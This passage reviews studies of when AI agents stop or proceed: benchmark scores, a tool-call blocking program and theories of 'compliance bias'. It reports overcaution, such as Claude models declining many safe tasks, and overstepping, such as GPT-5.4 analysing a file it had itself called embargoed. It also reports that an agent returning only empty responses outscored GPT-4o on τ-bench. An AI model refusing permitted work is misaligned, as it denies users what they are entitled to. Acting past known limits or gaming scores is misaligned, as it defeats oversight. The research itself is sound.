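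The average drop in helpfulness looks small partly because some models hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. More importantly, every request was missing something, so quitting was often sensible. The experiment can't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary, well-specified work. The link between quitting and safety is also partly built into the scoring, because an agent that stops before making a risky tool call gets the full 3 points for safety.

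Liu and colleagues' pairs do measure how much caution hurts performance on well-specified tasks. They added a strongly worded instruction to check each request and decline if anything was wrong. They wrote it knowing the eight kinds of problem in the benchmark, which probably made it more effective than a typical company's prompt would be. Gemini 3 Flash's paired score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 36.9% to 58.2%. Opus 4.7's fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, because it declined 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%. An instruction to be careful therefore helps a model that acts too readily but can lower the score of one that is already cautious.

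### Blocking the action from outside

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a program that checks each tool call before it runs. It blocks the call if a required detail is missing or the user hasn't approved the action, and it checks whether the agent has confirmed the state of the system. It then directs the agent to ask the user, make one limited check or hand the task to a person. The program stops the agent by rule, so the agent doesn't have to learn when to abstain.

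Seven models were tested on 120 hazardous requests and 24 safe ones, all about staff records or computer servers. The table shows how often four of the models stopped on the hazardous requests and completed the safe ones.

| Model | No safety instruction | Safety instruction | Instruction and checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
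| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The program probably caused much of the improvement on hazardous requests, since it can block a call whatever the model decides. The recovery on safe requests is harder to interpret, because the researchers added the program together with an instruction to proceed if the user had already confirmed the action. That instruction alone might explain much of GPT-4o's rise from 4% to 92%. There were also only 24 safe requests, so each one moves the score by about 4 points.

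Some of the expected answers again depend on the designer's preferences. In one hazardous request, a user asks the agent to pay a named employee a $5,000 bonus for a stated reason, and the agent is expected to ask for explicit approval before paying. A company with strict payment rules would want that, but another might treat the request itself as approval.

A third study from 2026, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang, looks at how quickly agents stop. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts existing shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tests to make some tasks impossible, for example because the item to buy doesn't exist. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, agents that successfully stopped made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls after the problem became visible, depending on the model.

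### Why do the agents act?

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame the incentives in training and testing, which they call *compliance bias*. They point to raters' preference for confident answers and to benchmarks that give credit only for completing the task. Such scoring always favours acting, just as an exam with no penalty for errors favours guessing. In one database test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checks. Some web tests give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

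Scores can also reward inaction by accident. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, higher than GPT-4o. Training an agent on that score could teach it to do nothing.

These incentives are plausible causes, but none of the agent tests examines them directly. The researchers observed what finished models did, without access to the training rewards or any value estimates. If an agent fails a test by acting at a 60% chance of success, it may have learned a low threshold from its reward, it may have a sensible threshold but estimate its chance at 90%, or it may have missed the problem altogether.

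As Liu and colleagues suggest, DeepSeek's shift toward acting is what one would expect from training that rewards action, but new training data or a different response to the system prompt could have the same effect. Telling Gemini 3 Flash to be careful lowered its c from 0.85 to 0.24 without retraining, so a model's readiness to act isn't fixed by its training reward.

The Claude models' results are hard to reconcile with a general bias toward proceeding. Opus 4.6 completed only 29% of the safe requests when it had no safety instruction, even though the prompt told it not to delay. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat this as an opposite form of compliance bias. But if the term covers both acting too often and stopping too often, almost any pattern of errors would count as evidence for it. The test also can't show whether the caution comes from human feedback, a penalty for errors or something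 else in training.

Some failures show that detecting a problem isn't enough to make a model abstain. GPT-5.4 described a file as confidential and under embargo, then produced an analysis of its contents anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a question can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models had the same gap between detection and abstention, but the researchers had set the reward themselves and could trace the bluffing to it.
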